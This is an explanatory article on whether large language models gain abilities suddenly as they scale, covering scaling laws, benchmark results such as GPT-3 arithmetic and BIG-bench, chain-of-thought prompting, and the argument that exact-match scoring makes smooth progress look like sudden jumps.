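# Do New Abilities of Large Language Models Appear Suddenly with Scale, and Should Models Be Judged by What They Can Generate?

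## What does it mean for an ability to emerge with scale?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. From about 2021, researchers began to report that some abilities, such as three-digit addition, were missing from small models and present in large ones, with little gradual improvement in between. They called these abilities emergent. Critics replied that many of the jumps result from how the tests are scored. The dispute matters for whether anyone can forecast a model's abilities before paying to train it, and for how models should be ranked. If new abilities can't be foreseen from a model's prediction error, that may be a reason to judge the model by what it can write or solve instead of by how well it predicts text.

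### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a collection of web pages containing about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens. Given any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage (lecture notes, Vassar College, *Large Language Models Part 2*, 2025). The same model can therefore write an answer or rate one that somebody else wrote.

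A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. They start out random, and an algorithm shifts them a little at a time to make the token that actually came next more probable. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on emergence that nobody enters facts or grammar by hand.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that set off much of the interest in scale, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, which implies roughly 300 billion tokens by this rule. "Scale" can refer to the parameters, the compute or the amount of training data, and the distinction often matters.

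The loss (in full, the cross-entropy loss) measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not train on. At each position in the text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39, and a model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as exp(loss). A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, which means that the model is as unsure as somebody choosing among four equally likely tokens.

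No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because text can nearly always continue in more than one way. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) splits the expected loss into the entropy of language, which is unavoidable, and an excess caused by the model's shortcomings. Text alone does not show how large each part is. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated the unavoidable part for images and video, but they could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even from GPT-3's results.

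A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as scale grows. For training compute C the usual form is

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

where E is the floor, a and b are positive constants, and a·C^(−b) is the reducible part of the loss. Take b = 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by 29%. Halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. If the floor were 1.5 and the reducible part 1.0 (invented figures), the tenfold increase would bring the loss from 2.50 down to 2.39 and the perplexity from 12.2 to 10.9.

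The exponent is realistic. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.050 for compute, although they fitted their curve without a floor, so their 11% reduction applies to the whole loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found about the same figure using a different set of models. Some of Kaplan and colleagues' trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, but they are still only fits to data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the power law as an open question.

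### From loss to test scores

People usually want a model that can add, translate or answer questions about law, rather than a low loss for its own sake. They measure such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Testers often use few-shot prompting, which GPT-3 made popular. They write a few solved examples into the prompt, such as three sums with their answers, and then add an unsolved one for the model to complete. The model picks up what it can about the task from the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

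Two scoring rules are common. Exact match gives a point only if every part of the answer is right, so answering 1,101 instead of 1,111 scores the same as leaving a blank. Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model ranks the correct option highest. The chance level, which is the score that guessing would earn, is 25% with four options and practically zero when the model has to produce a long number without options to choose from. A flat line at 25% on one graph and at zero on another can therefore both mean that the model does no better than guessing.

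*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a much-cited set of results on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Yet Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to parameter count implies that the loss falls smoothly over that whole range, by only about 23%.

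The two facts are compatible because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the answers to sums make up a tiny share of it. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) models the reducible loss as a total over many separate patterns, a few common and most rare, which a language model learns in order of importance as it grows. On this account, the total can fall smoothly even if each pattern is learned over a short range of scale. But this shows only that abilities could appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, and experiments are needed to tell whether they do.

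### Four claims in one word

Most researchers start from the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a paper written mainly at Google. It defines an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper also says that performance stays near chance up to a threshold and then rises well above chance, that nobody could have predicted this rise by extrapolating from smaller models, and that the tasks do not appear explicitly in the training. CSET points out that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's importance rests on both.

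"Emergent" can mean that an ability is new at larger scale, that it appears suddenly, that nobody could predict it, or that nobody trained the model for it. In practice, an ability can have some of these properties without the others.

An ability can be new at larger scale and still have developed gradually. CSET compares this to basketball, where professional players have skills they lacked at age five because they improved steadily. Change can also be sudden without a model getting larger. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, discusses grokking, which OpenAI researchers reported in 2022. A small network first memorises its training examples and does no better than chance on new ones. Then, after much more training on the same data, its accuracy on new examples climbs towards perfect. This improvement is sudden, even though the researchers had trained the network on exactly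 that task.

A sudden rise may be predictable. According to CSET, Stanford researchers found that accuracy on each digit of a sum improves smoothly with scale, and they could use this to work out where the score for whole sums would shoot up. A score may also stay at chance for a long time and then climb gradually. Such a climb is unpredictable, even though it is gradual, because the flat stretch gives no sign of where it will start. Something similar happened on a test of word meanings, where GPT-3 stayed at chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design was the reason, but a larger model of the same general design later beat chance.

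An ability can also appear only at larger scale when models have been trained for it. Wei and colleagues' list includes eight-digit addition by models that researchers had fine-tuned to write out the intermediate steps, which helped only models with about 40 million parameters or more. Conversely, something a model was not trained for can appear without any change of scale. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, in which investigators found what looked like a representation of the board.

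Of the four claims, "never trained for" is the hardest to establish. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found that researchers use "emergent" for properties a model has without explicit training, but also for properties it learned from its training data, which is nearly the opposite. They argue that the first usage is itself ambiguous, because the training data may have contained no relevant text, or may have contained some without the developers knowing. ChatGPT can produce plausible-looking chess moves, but the web is full of chess transcripts, so this is not evidence that the ability arose without relevant training data. Showing that the data contained nothing relevant would require a method for tracing a model's outputs back to its training text, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of none. Writing new test questions only partly solves the problem, since a new question may closely resemble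 an old one. They cite a finding that about 30% of the test items in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets.

This is a good reason to keep Wei and colleagues' one-line definition of an emergent ability and to ask for separate evidence for any claim beyond it. It helps to have a separate word for suddenness, so "jump" here means a rise from near chance to well above chance over a small part of the tested range of scale.

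### What a handful of models can show

A jump in this sense is weaker than a discontinuity, which is a literal break in the curve. It has to be weaker because researchers test a finite number of models, and one can draw an unbroken curve through any finite set of points, however steep it must be in places. Training models of intermediate sizes can narrow the interval in which the rise takes place but can never shrink it to nothing, if only because parameters come in whole numbers. A finite set of tests can't prove that the curve is smooth either, since widely spaced points on a gentle slope may have a step hidden between them.

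The tested model sizes are also far apart. In the addition results, 72 of the 80 percentage points of improvement come between the model with 13 billion parameters and the one with 175 billion, a thirteenfold difference in size. The ability may have appeared suddenly at 100 billion parameters or improved steadily across that range; the three scores are consistent with either. Rogers and Luccioni make this objection about model families in general, whose common sizes were 13 billion, 70 billion and more than 150 billion parameters, and they expect intermediate sizes would show a smooth transition.

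Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, granted the point about sizes in a later reply but thought that problems still differ in an interesting way. On some problems, a model with a thousandth of the compute is enough to predict a larger model's performance, while on others a model with half the compute is not. Rogers and Luccioni answer that the comparison is unfair. The thousandfold case comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose developers knew which test they wanted to forecast and had tuned their methods for predictability. Nobody had prepared the other tests in that way. Their objection seems right, but it doesn't answer Wei's question of whether the same preparation would have worked for the difficult tasks.

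The horizontal axis can also make a steady rise look sudden. Graphs of ability against scale nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the scale by the same factor. A score that rises by half a percentage point for every billion parameters would be 0.1% at 200 million parameters, 1% at 2 billion, 10% at 20 billion and 100% at 200 billion. On an ordinary axis this is a straight line. On a logarithmic axis the four points are equally spaced horizontally, so the curve looks nearly flat for the first two thirds of the graph and then rises steeply.

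A logarithmic axis is a reasonable choice, because scaling laws are straight lines on such axes once the floor has been subtracted, and developers plan their budgets in multiples. But a rise that fills a narrow band of the graph may represent a tenfold increase in compute, with the money and time that involves. Whether a rise looks like a "jump" also depends on the range of models tested. If a researcher adds a few tiny models at the left end of the graph, the same rise takes up a smaller part of it and looks more abrupt.

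The scale at which an ability seems to emerge also depends on how scale is measured. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla has 70 billion, but they were trained with a similar amount of compute. If both models have an ability that their smaller relatives lack, it appears at about the same point on a graph of compute, but at points a factor of four apart on a graph of parameters. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure captures scale, and that better training data could bring out an ability in a smaller model. The threshold they report for a task is therefore specific to a family of models and the way it was trained.

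### The older meaning of emergence

Emergence was a scientific term long before language models existed. The physicist Philip Anderson gave the idea its best-known modern statement in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) highlights the essay's claim that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Chemistry obeys the laws of physics, but nobody could infer chemistry from those laws alone. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) traced "emergent" to nineteenth-century debates about evolution, where it described properties that do not already exist in the material a thing is made of. Wetness, for example, is a property of water but not of a single water molecule (McKenzie, 2025, *Emergence*). Wei and colleagues place their use of the term in this tradition. Their general definition, adapted from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt,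 is that emergence occurs when quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in its behaviour.

Krakauer and colleagues reject the claim. They say a system shows emergence when a new and much shorter description of it becomes possible, one that predicts its behaviour without the underlying details. An engineer can forecast the flow of a liquid from bulk properties such as pressure and total mass, without knowing where any molecule is. In the shift from molecules to fluids "there is no requirement for discontinuity", and a surprising rise in a benchmark score is not evidence that a shorter description has become available. A computer program that lacks its last control loop does not work at all, and adding the loop makes it work completely, so its performance can jump without any emergence. They also doubt the analogy with freezing or boiling, because temperature is a single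 number, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent parameters and a vast body of human writing.

Havlík finds Wei and colleagues' approach "too phenomenological", meaning that it describes how an ability looks from outside and ignores what produces it. If developers had only ever built very large models, there would be no small models to compare them with, and the definition would not apply to any ability, even though the abilities would have the same causes. He also thinks it would be unfortunate if the steepness of a curve on a graph decided whether something had emerged.

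Both objections show that a steep curve does not prove emergence in Anderson's sense. McKenzie's review supports them, since it defines emergence by novelty and finds that nobody has shown discontinuity or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient for novelty. However, the two objections lead to very different conclusions. Havlík concludes that the abilities of deep neural networks are emergent whether they appear smoothly or abruptly, because no one can derive them from the behaviour of single artificial neurons. CSET likewise accepts that every ability of a trained network is emergent in the older sense. But a word that covers every ability cannot distinguish those that appear suddenly from those that improve gradually, and anyone who wants to know what the next model will do still needs that distinction.

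Krakauer and colleagues' criterion is more demanding but more useful, because an investigator can test it by looking for a compact mechanism inside the network. They regard internal models such as OthelloGPT's board as the most suggestive evidence so far, but they hesitate even there. One later study described the supposed board as a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the network uses it to choose moves is weak. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt the same criterion and report that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not yet been tested against it.

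## What did the early experiments on sudden abilities find?

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The developers had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and they tested whether it could do arithmetic. They generated 2,000 random problems of each of ten kinds, put solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exactly correct answers. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, solved 100% of two-digit additions, 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. It solved about a quarter of the four-digit problems and a tenth of the five-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit problems and less than 10% of every other kind.

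A model trained on a large part of the web might have seen the answers. The developers searched the training data for the three-digit problems in their test and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which looks more like an error in calculation than in recall. Still, models of that period had probably not learned the full schoolbook procedure. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that their accuracy at arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers in a problem appear in text, whereas a person who can add does about as well on rare numbers as on common ones.

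The GPT-3 paper also reports how the same models did on five kinds of word puzzle, such as recovering "inevitably" from "lyinevitab". Scores mostly rose smoothly with the number of parameters, up to 67% on the easiest puzzle, removing stray punctuation. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word. So even within one family of models, some artificial tasks showed a jump and others didn't.

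In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that developers can forecast a model's loss but not its specific abilities, including any harmful ones. Their first example was GPT-3's three-digit addition, where accuracy jumped from 8% to 80% between the two largest models. They compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

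They added two more cases. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a Google experiment on writing short programs, the share of generated programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The programming result is the least impressive in absolute terms, but its rise falls within the narrowest range of model sizes, a factor of two compared with thirteen for the steep part of the addition curve.

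### BIG-bench and its two scores

Three examples can't show whether jumps are common. In 2022, Srivastava and colleagues released BIG-bench, a benchmark of 204 tasks that made a broader search possible. The tasks came from 450 authors at 132 institutions, including teams at OpenAI and Google and people from the wider AI and software communities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes tasks ranging from biology and physics to common sense, logic puzzles and tests of social bias. Contributors looked for problems they believed were beyond the models of the day, and human raters also attempted tasks to provide a baseline.

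Some of the tasks were too hard. One contributor's thesis, *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), describes a multiple-choice task about interpreting symbols on which every model stayed near 20%, the score expected from guessing. The average human rater scored 36%, and the best raters got everything right.

The project ran models with anything from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters on these tasks, and it needed a way to sort the resulting curves. Srivastava and colleagues defined two scores for this, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, set out as follows. Put the models in order of size and write down the step in performance from each model to the next. Let I be the difference between the best and the worst performance, with a minus sign if the best one belongs to a smaller model than the worst. Then

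linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

The only difference is between mean and median. Suppose five models score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40%. Every step is 10, so both measures come to 40/10 = 4. Now suppose that they score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40%. The steps are 1, 1, 1 and 36. The one large step dominates the mean, and linearity drops to about 2.2. The median ignores it, and breakthroughness rises to 39. (These scores are invented.)

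The formulas use the models' sizes only to put the models in order, which weakens any result based on them. If the five models in the second example had 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 billion parameters, their performance would be exactly proportional to size, but breakthroughness would still be 39. A gap in the range of model sizes can therefore look like a breakthrough. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) used the two scores to pick out 12 linear and 6 breakthrough tasks, but found the scores insufficient by themselves, and its researchers also checked the curves by eye.

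According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, tasks that draw heavily on knowledge or memorisation improved gradually and predictably. Breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or components, and on tasks with brittle metrics, meaning scoring rules under which a small change in the output can turn a failure into a success. The people who introduced breakthroughness therefore already suspected that scoring was partly responsible for the breakthroughs.

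### Where scores left chance level

In their paper on emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues collected published curves from several families of models and trained no new models. They looked for tasks on which performance stayed near chance and then rose well above it. Their case depends on how many models each family contained and how far apart in scale those models were.

| Family | Developer | Number of sizes | Parameters | Increase in training compute from second-largest to largest |
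|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 8 | 125 million to 175 billion | 14-fold |
| LaMDA | Google | 13 | 2.1 million to 137 billion | 5-fold |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 4 | 417 million to 280 billion | 43-fold |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 4 | 417 million to 70 billion | 66-fold |
| PaLM | Google | 3 | 8 billion to 540 billion | 9-fold |

The next table lists, for five of the tasks, the first model that did clearly better than chance on each and the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

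| Task | First model above chance | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2 × 10^22 |
| | LaMDA, 68 billion | 10^23 |
| Transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Unscrambling words | LaMDA, 137 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average over all subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion; Gopher, 280 billion; Chinchilla, 70 billion | 3 to 6 × 10^23 |
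| Word in Context (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The thresholds are less precise than they look. Wei and colleagues describe transliteration and unscrambling as emerging at around the same scale as arithmetic, but the models in the table come from a list Wei drew up afterwards, which places both tasks at a larger scale. Deciding where a noisy curve rises above chance is partly a matter of judgement. On MMLU, nobody had tested a Chinchilla or Gopher model between 7 billion parameters, where scores were at chance, and the largest size. The largest models' scores had risen most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics.

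The strength of the evidence is its breadth. In three model families from two developers, small models did no better than guessing on MMLU, while the largest scored well above chance. The tasks include both multiple-choice and free-form answers, so all-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't explain every case. Wei and colleagues raised that possible explanation and tested it on three BIG-bench tasks that require written answers. The sharp rise remained when they used metrics that give partial credit for overlap with the correct text.

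Wei and colleagues also computed the loss on the correct answers for six tasks that LaMDA models had suddenly become able to do. The loss fell as the models grew, even among models whose test scores were no better than chance, so small models were improving in a way that the scores did not measure. Wei and colleagues thought this did not explain why the scores rose suddenly, and they could not use it to predict the scale at which the rise would occur. Schaeffer and colleagues later based their case against emergence mainly on the choice of metric.

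### The list of 137 abilities

Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists all the examples known at the time. The 137, a number people have long cited in discussions of emergence, are made up of 67 tasks from BIG-bench, 51 subjects from MMLU, 7 tasks from individual papers and 12 techniques for prompting or training a model.

Wei and colleagues chose the BIG-bench tasks by hand. Two of them went through 210 tasks (slightly more than the official count) and labelled a task emergent only if both agreed that performance was near chance up to some scale and well above chance after it. They set no numerical rule, because any cut-off for "near chance" would also have been arbitrary. They labelled 67 tasks as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. On another 45, no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these descriptions, in many cases because scores did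 not depend on scale or because the task had too few examples.

About a third of the tasks showed the pattern, and nearly as many improved smoothly. Wei and colleagues used contributors' keywords to check whether some kinds of task were especially prone to emergence, and found no clear trend. Analogical reasoning and emotional understanding were among the keywords with the most emergence. Arithmetic and mathematics ranked low, which surprised them because the discussion of emergence had started with such tasks. The annotations show why. They put "modified arithmetic" in the emergent class and several versions of "simple arithmetic" in the smooth one. A third task, called just "arithmetic", fits neither class because it emerged at about 1 billion parameters, earlier than their categories allowed for. Whether arithmetic counts as emergent seems to depend a good deal on how the questions are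 set.

The MMLU entries are weaker evidence. All 51 come from the Chinchilla family, which had four sizes, and 44 of them first appear in the 70-billion-parameter model, which used 66 times as much training compute as the next one down. These 44 entries, nearly a third of the list, show that the large model could answer questions in many subjects that the smaller one could not, but they can't show that it acquired the ability suddenly. They also aren't 44 independent discoveries, because a single improvement, such as getting better at the multiple-choice format, could raise scores in many subjects at once.

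The 25 BIG-bench tasks that only the largest PaLM model could do have a similar problem. Each task's curve has only one point above chance, the one for the largest model. The list is a good catalogue of abilities that meet the one-line definition, but it overstates the number of jumps.

### Techniques that helped only large models

Wei and colleagues called the twelve techniques on the list emergent in a different sense, because each helped large models but made no difference to small ones or made them worse. The most important is chain-of-thought prompting, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced for problems that take several steps. It is a form of few-shot prompting in which each example shows the working before the answer, and the model tends to do the same on the new question. The researchers wrote eight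 worked examples themselves and used them for most of their tests on mathematical word problems.

They tried this on models from 350 million to 540 billion parameters. Small models wrote steps that were "fluent but illogical", and they did worse than when they answered directly. Gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, writing out the steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. The largest PaLM model, given only eight examples in its prompt, beat the previous best system, a GPT-3 model that researchers had fine-tuned and paired with a second model to check its answers. On problems that needed only one step, the technique helped very little or lowered scores.

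The researchers tested several explanations. To check whether models simply benefited from more computation before answering, they had models print a row of dots instead of the written steps. To check whether the examples only helped models access relevant knowledge, they put the steps after the answer. In both tests, performance was about the same as with ordinary prompting, so the steps had to have content and come before the answer to help. The researchers also read 50 solutions in which the largest LaMDA model had reached the right answer, and the reasoning was sound in all but two.

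Among the LaMDA models tested, chain-of-thought prompting first helped at 68 billion parameters, or about 10^23 operations of training compute. The next smaller model had 8 billion parameters, so the benefit may have begun anywhere between those two sizes, and "about 100 billion" is only a rough estimate of the threshold.

A crossover is also weaker evidence of suddenness than a jump. If accuracy with written steps starts lower than accuracy without them but climbs faster, the two curves must cross somewhere, even if both are smooth. The technique then goes from harmful to helpful at that point without any abrupt change in the model. The crossover still matters in practice, because someone who had tried chain-of-thought prompting only on small models would have concluded that it did not work.

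Other techniques followed the same pattern. One was instruction tuning, or fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it can follow new ones. In the first experiments, it hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped at 68 billion. Another was asking a model to propose an answer and then estimate the probability that the answer was true. This predicted which questions a model would get right better than the standard method did only at 52 billion parameters, the largest size that Anthropic tested. Four other entries on Wei's list are refinements of chain-of-thought prompting, such as sampling many chains and taking a majority vote on the answer, so they need a model that can already produce a sensible chain.

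### Thresholds that moved

Wei and colleagues gave examples showing that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion were near chance, while PaLM with 62 billion was above it. That PaLM model was smaller than both and used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggested that the cause might be PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or its different way of splitting numbers into tokens. Retraining the models with one difference at a time to test these explanations was too expensive.

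The model size needed for instruction tuning to work fell soon after the first experiments. Other researchers got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers human raters preferred to those of much larger models. Wei and colleagues expected more such reductions in scale, but warned that some abilities might never emerge and that others might emerge but stop improving before they became useful.

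Later work supports them on the importance of data. The Decoder's news report *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* describes experiments with the OLMo family of language models. The researchers varied how often the training text included a rare task, modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Only the larger models learned the general rule, and only if the task came up often enough. The size at which models gain an ability can therefore depend partly on their training data.

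A model no longer needs to be large to do addition if it is trained specifically for it. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from scratch only on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. To make the task easier, they had the networks write the answer backwards, starting with the units, and labelled each digit with its position. The smallest networks always failed on the longer sums. In the experiments that varied the width of six-layer networks, some training runs began to succeed at two attention heads per layer (a head is a component that uses information from earlier tokens). With the usual proportions, a network of that size has about 1.2 million parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as the GPT-3 model that got 8% of three-digit sums right. Each run took at most six hours on a single graphics processor.

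The comparison is uneven because GPT-3 had to learn arithmetic incidentally from ordinary text, while the small networks could do nothing but arithmetic. Still, it rules out one explanation of the 2020 curve, that addition is too complex for a network with fewer than tens of billions of parameters. GPT-3 needed that many to learn addition as a by-product of predicting web text, with the data and number format that OpenAI happened to use.

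## How can the choice of metric make steady progress look sudden?

A model can get steadily better at choosing each token of an answer while its score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explains at least some of the jumps other researchers had reported. They defined an emergent ability as a sharp and unpredictable change in a model's outputs on a specific task as scale grows, which is narrower than Wei and colleagues' one-line definition. They did not dispute that large models can do things that small ones can't.

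### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose that the loss per token on a task's correct answers falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Schaeffer and colleagues used this formula only as an illustration, and their argument needs no more than a loss that falls smoothly. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the chance of producing the right token is

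p = exp(−loss)

which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has K tokens and errors are independent of one another, then

chance of a wholly right answer ≈ p^K

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ K(1 − p)

Exact match measures the first of these. For the second, the researchers used token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. (The formula ignores the extra cost of answers that are too long or too short.) For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores behave very differently:

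| Chance p of each token being right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than three percentage points to exact match, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. Each increase reduces the number of wrong tokens by two.

The formula also works backwards. The negative logarithm of an exact-match score gives the total loss on an answer, whatever its length. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition (1%, 8% and 80%) correspond to total losses of about 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. A single power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.9, passes close to all three points, so the best-known jump of all is compatible with smooth improvement. (This is a rough calculation. It treats every sum as equally hard and assumes that the model draws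 its tokens at random according to their probabilities.)

But the loss on the sums fell by about 95% between the smallest of these models and the largest, while Kaplan and colleagues' formula implies a fall of about 23% for text in general. The scoring rule can explain why a smooth curve looks like a jump, but not why the models got better at sums so much faster than at predicting text.

### When errors are not independent

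In a footnote, Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption "is not true", but defend it on the ground that the resulting curves look like the published ones. With p = 0.9 and ten tokens, independence gives an exact-match score of 35%. If errors always came together, so that each answer was either entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match would be 90% and would rise as steadily as p. If every answer contained exactly one error in a random place, exact match would be zero. The average number of wrong tokens is one in all three cases, because it is the sum of each token's chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. The partial-credit score therefore rises smoothly with or without independence, but the sharp rise in exact match depends on that assumption.

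Errors cluster when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has p = 0.99 on half of the questions and p = 0.5 on the other half. Its average p is 0.745, so the formula predicts an exact match of 5%. The actual figure would be 45%, nearly all of it from the easy half. A test that mixes easy and hard questions should therefore show a gentler rise than the table suggests.

Tokens within an answer differ in difficulty too. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that these account for most of the risk of error while the rest become nearly certain. If a ten-token answer had one difficult token, exact match would roughly equal the model's accuracy on that token, and the answer's length would hardly matter. Their paper synthesizes other people's results, though, and nobody has yet measured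 the error rates for both kinds of token on the same benchmark.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how errors build up over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each step the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, a model would have a better than even chance of completing 68 steps without a mistake. The best model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, had a less than even chance of completing 15.

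The model's accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Some of the decline came from the growing length of the text, since accuracy still fell when the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones. The rest came from the model's own mistakes. When the researchers put wrong totals into the history, later answers got worse. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering.

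These two causes affect the metrics differently. When one error leads to others, the later errors don't lower exact match, because the answer is already wrong, but they do add to the count of wrong tokens. If accuracy declines over the course of an answer even without earlier mistakes, exact match on long answers is lower than you would expect from accuracy on the first step.

### Abilities too small to register

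A test with too few questions can also hide progress. On a test with 1,000 questions, the lowest score above zero is 0.1%. A model whose true success rate is 0.1% will get one question right on average, but it will score zero on 37% of such tests. A model with a true success rate of 0.01% will score zero on 90% of them.

If answers are ten tokens long, doubling p from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance of a fully correct answer about a thousandfold, from about one in ten million to one in ten thousand. But the model would usually score zero on a 1,000-question test both before and after, so the graph stays flat while the model improves quickly in relative terms.

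Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the test's resolution and compare it to estimating a coin's bias. After F flips, one can state the share of heads only to the nearest 1/F. Partial credit reduces the problem because every token counts as an observation, so 1,000 ten-token answers provide 10,000 observations. Without partial credit, researchers need more questions or more attempts at each question. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) uses more attempts, sampling answers until one passes. This makes very low pass rates measurable and may make them useful for forecasting.

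### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models that OpenAI let outside users query, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with the number of parameters. Since the outputs were the same, only the scoring could explain the difference.

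They then generated more test questions to measure accuracy more finely. Even the smallest model now scored above chance on both tasks under exact match. Scores also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^K implies. This second result is more persuasive because the formula predicts a specific pattern across answer lengths, not just a smoother curve.

Berti and colleagues, however, point out irregularities in the supposedly smooth curves and note that the paper reports only a "qualitative" match with its formula, with no statistical test of the fit. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the graph of the larger test, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same height as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. Exact-match accuracy still rose from under 10% to nearly 100% for some answer lengths, and they see no reason to say that the jump had disappeared.

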